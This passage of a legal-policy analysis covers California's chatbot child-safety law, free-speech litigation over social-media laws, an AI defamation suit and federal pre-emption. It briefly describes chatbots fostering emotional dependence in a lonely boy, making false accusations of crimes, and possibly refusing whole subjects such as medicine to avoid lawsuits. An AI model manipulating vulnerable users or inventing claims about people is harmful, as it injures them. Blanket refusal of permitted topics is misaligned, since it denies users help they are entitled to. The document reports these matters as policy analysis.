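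FIRE expects the same fear to affect AI developers more strongly. A developer cannot read every answer in advance the way a publisher can read a book before selling it. To avoid lawsuits, it might have its chatbot refuse whole subjects, such as medicine or household chemicals. This would be another way for the law to change competitors' products, though most users would not welcome it.

Plaintiffs answer that they are suing over design, and a recent social media case supports them. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and a judge upheld the verdict in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026), the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw. Meta expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

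Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than on social media. Meta built Instagram's endless scrolling, but other people wrote the posts. When a chatbot tells a lonely boy that only it understands him, the sentence is both the content and the result of the design. A missing age check or session limit is easier to challenge without punishing speech, and the *Garcia* court emphasised features of this kind.

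Calling something speech does not always protect it, either. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over its AI's false claims that he had committed crimes (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him*, 2026). The ruling does not mean he will win, because at that stage Delaware requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable.

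### Which state rules are most exposed

The best guide to how courts might treat Adam's Law is their treatment of social media laws. NetChoice, a trade association that represents companies such as Meta, Google and Amazon, has persuaded federal judges to block several of these. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025), Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) and Bissell (2026), in *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*, describe three of the rulings:

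| State law | What the judge blocked | Closest part of Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, November 2025 | Warnings to minors about social media's effects on health | Notices that the chatbot is an AI |
| Arkansas, December 2025 | A ban on features that companies know can be harmful | The duty to assess and reduce risks |
| Virginia, February 2026 | Limits on minors' use of social media | Limits of one hour per session and two hours per day |

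All three orders were preliminary, so the states could still win. The comparison is also imperfect, because social media carries other people's speech and a child who loses access to it loses contact with friends. California's required notice is legally safer than Colorado's warning, because "this is an AI" is a plain fact, whereas scientists disagree about how social media affects teenagers' health. States have had some success too. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-verification and parental-consent requirements while the case against them continued.

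In March 2025 a judge blocked California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, an earlier law on websites that children are likely to use. In 2026 the federal appeals court for California, the Ninth Circuit, refused to strike down the whole code as an unlawful restriction based on content, but parts of it remained blocked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, took account of that ruling.

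States may usually require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, and the committee considered the bill's notices a minimal burden. It thought the advertising rules would avoid the Design Code's vagueness problems because they were "clearly stated prohibitions", not subjective tests of what might harm a child.

The committee's free-speech analysis did not discuss the list of things a chatbot should not say to a child, although that is the part of the law most like a developer's model specification. By the committee's reasoning, some items on the list look vulnerable. A company can tell whether its chatbot claimed to be human, but it will find it much harder to tell when praise becomes "disproportionate to the context". The rule on obscene material is the safest, since the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. The romance rule falls in between because it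 is fairly clear and protects children, but restricts words that would be lawful in a novel for teenagers.

The bill's April version contained a severability clause, meant to keep the other provisions in force if a court strikes one down. If the final version of Adam's Law kept that clause, the law could lose its flattery rule and keep its age assurance and crisis protocol.

A partial defeat would affect competitors unequally. OpenAI would probably keep its own rules against romance and emotional dependence, while a companion app could bring back romantic characters for teenagers. OpenAI would then follow a stricter standard than its competitor, as it did before the law.

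### Federal pre-emption and the child safety exception

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on chatbots. A president cannot override them by executive order alone, but he can put pressure on the states. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules conflicting with the administration's policy.

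Under the order's child-safety exception, the draft law should not propose overriding otherwise lawful state protections for children. Adam's Law fits this exception well, but SB 243 fits it less well because its crisis protocol and its notice that a chatbot is artificial also cover adults. A federal law with this exception might leave California's rules for teenagers in place but remove some of the state's protections for everyone else.

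The exception also limits only what officials propose to Congress. The task force could still challenge laws that fall within it, and Congress could ignore it. Developers would have a reason to argue over what it covers. For example, a company could accept that a ban on simulated romance protects children but describe independent audits as general regulation of AI.

Congress has so far been reluctant to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 without waiting for federal AI rules.

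If Congress passes a national law, its effect on competition will depend on whether it sets minimum or maximum requirements. If it sets a minimum, California could keep its time limits and audits, and operators there would follow both sets of rules. If it sets a maximum, companies could drop any California safeguard that the federal law did not require. The law's wording would also determine whether families could still sue for negligence and states could still sue for deception, since those claims rest on general laws that a ban on state AI regulation might not cover.
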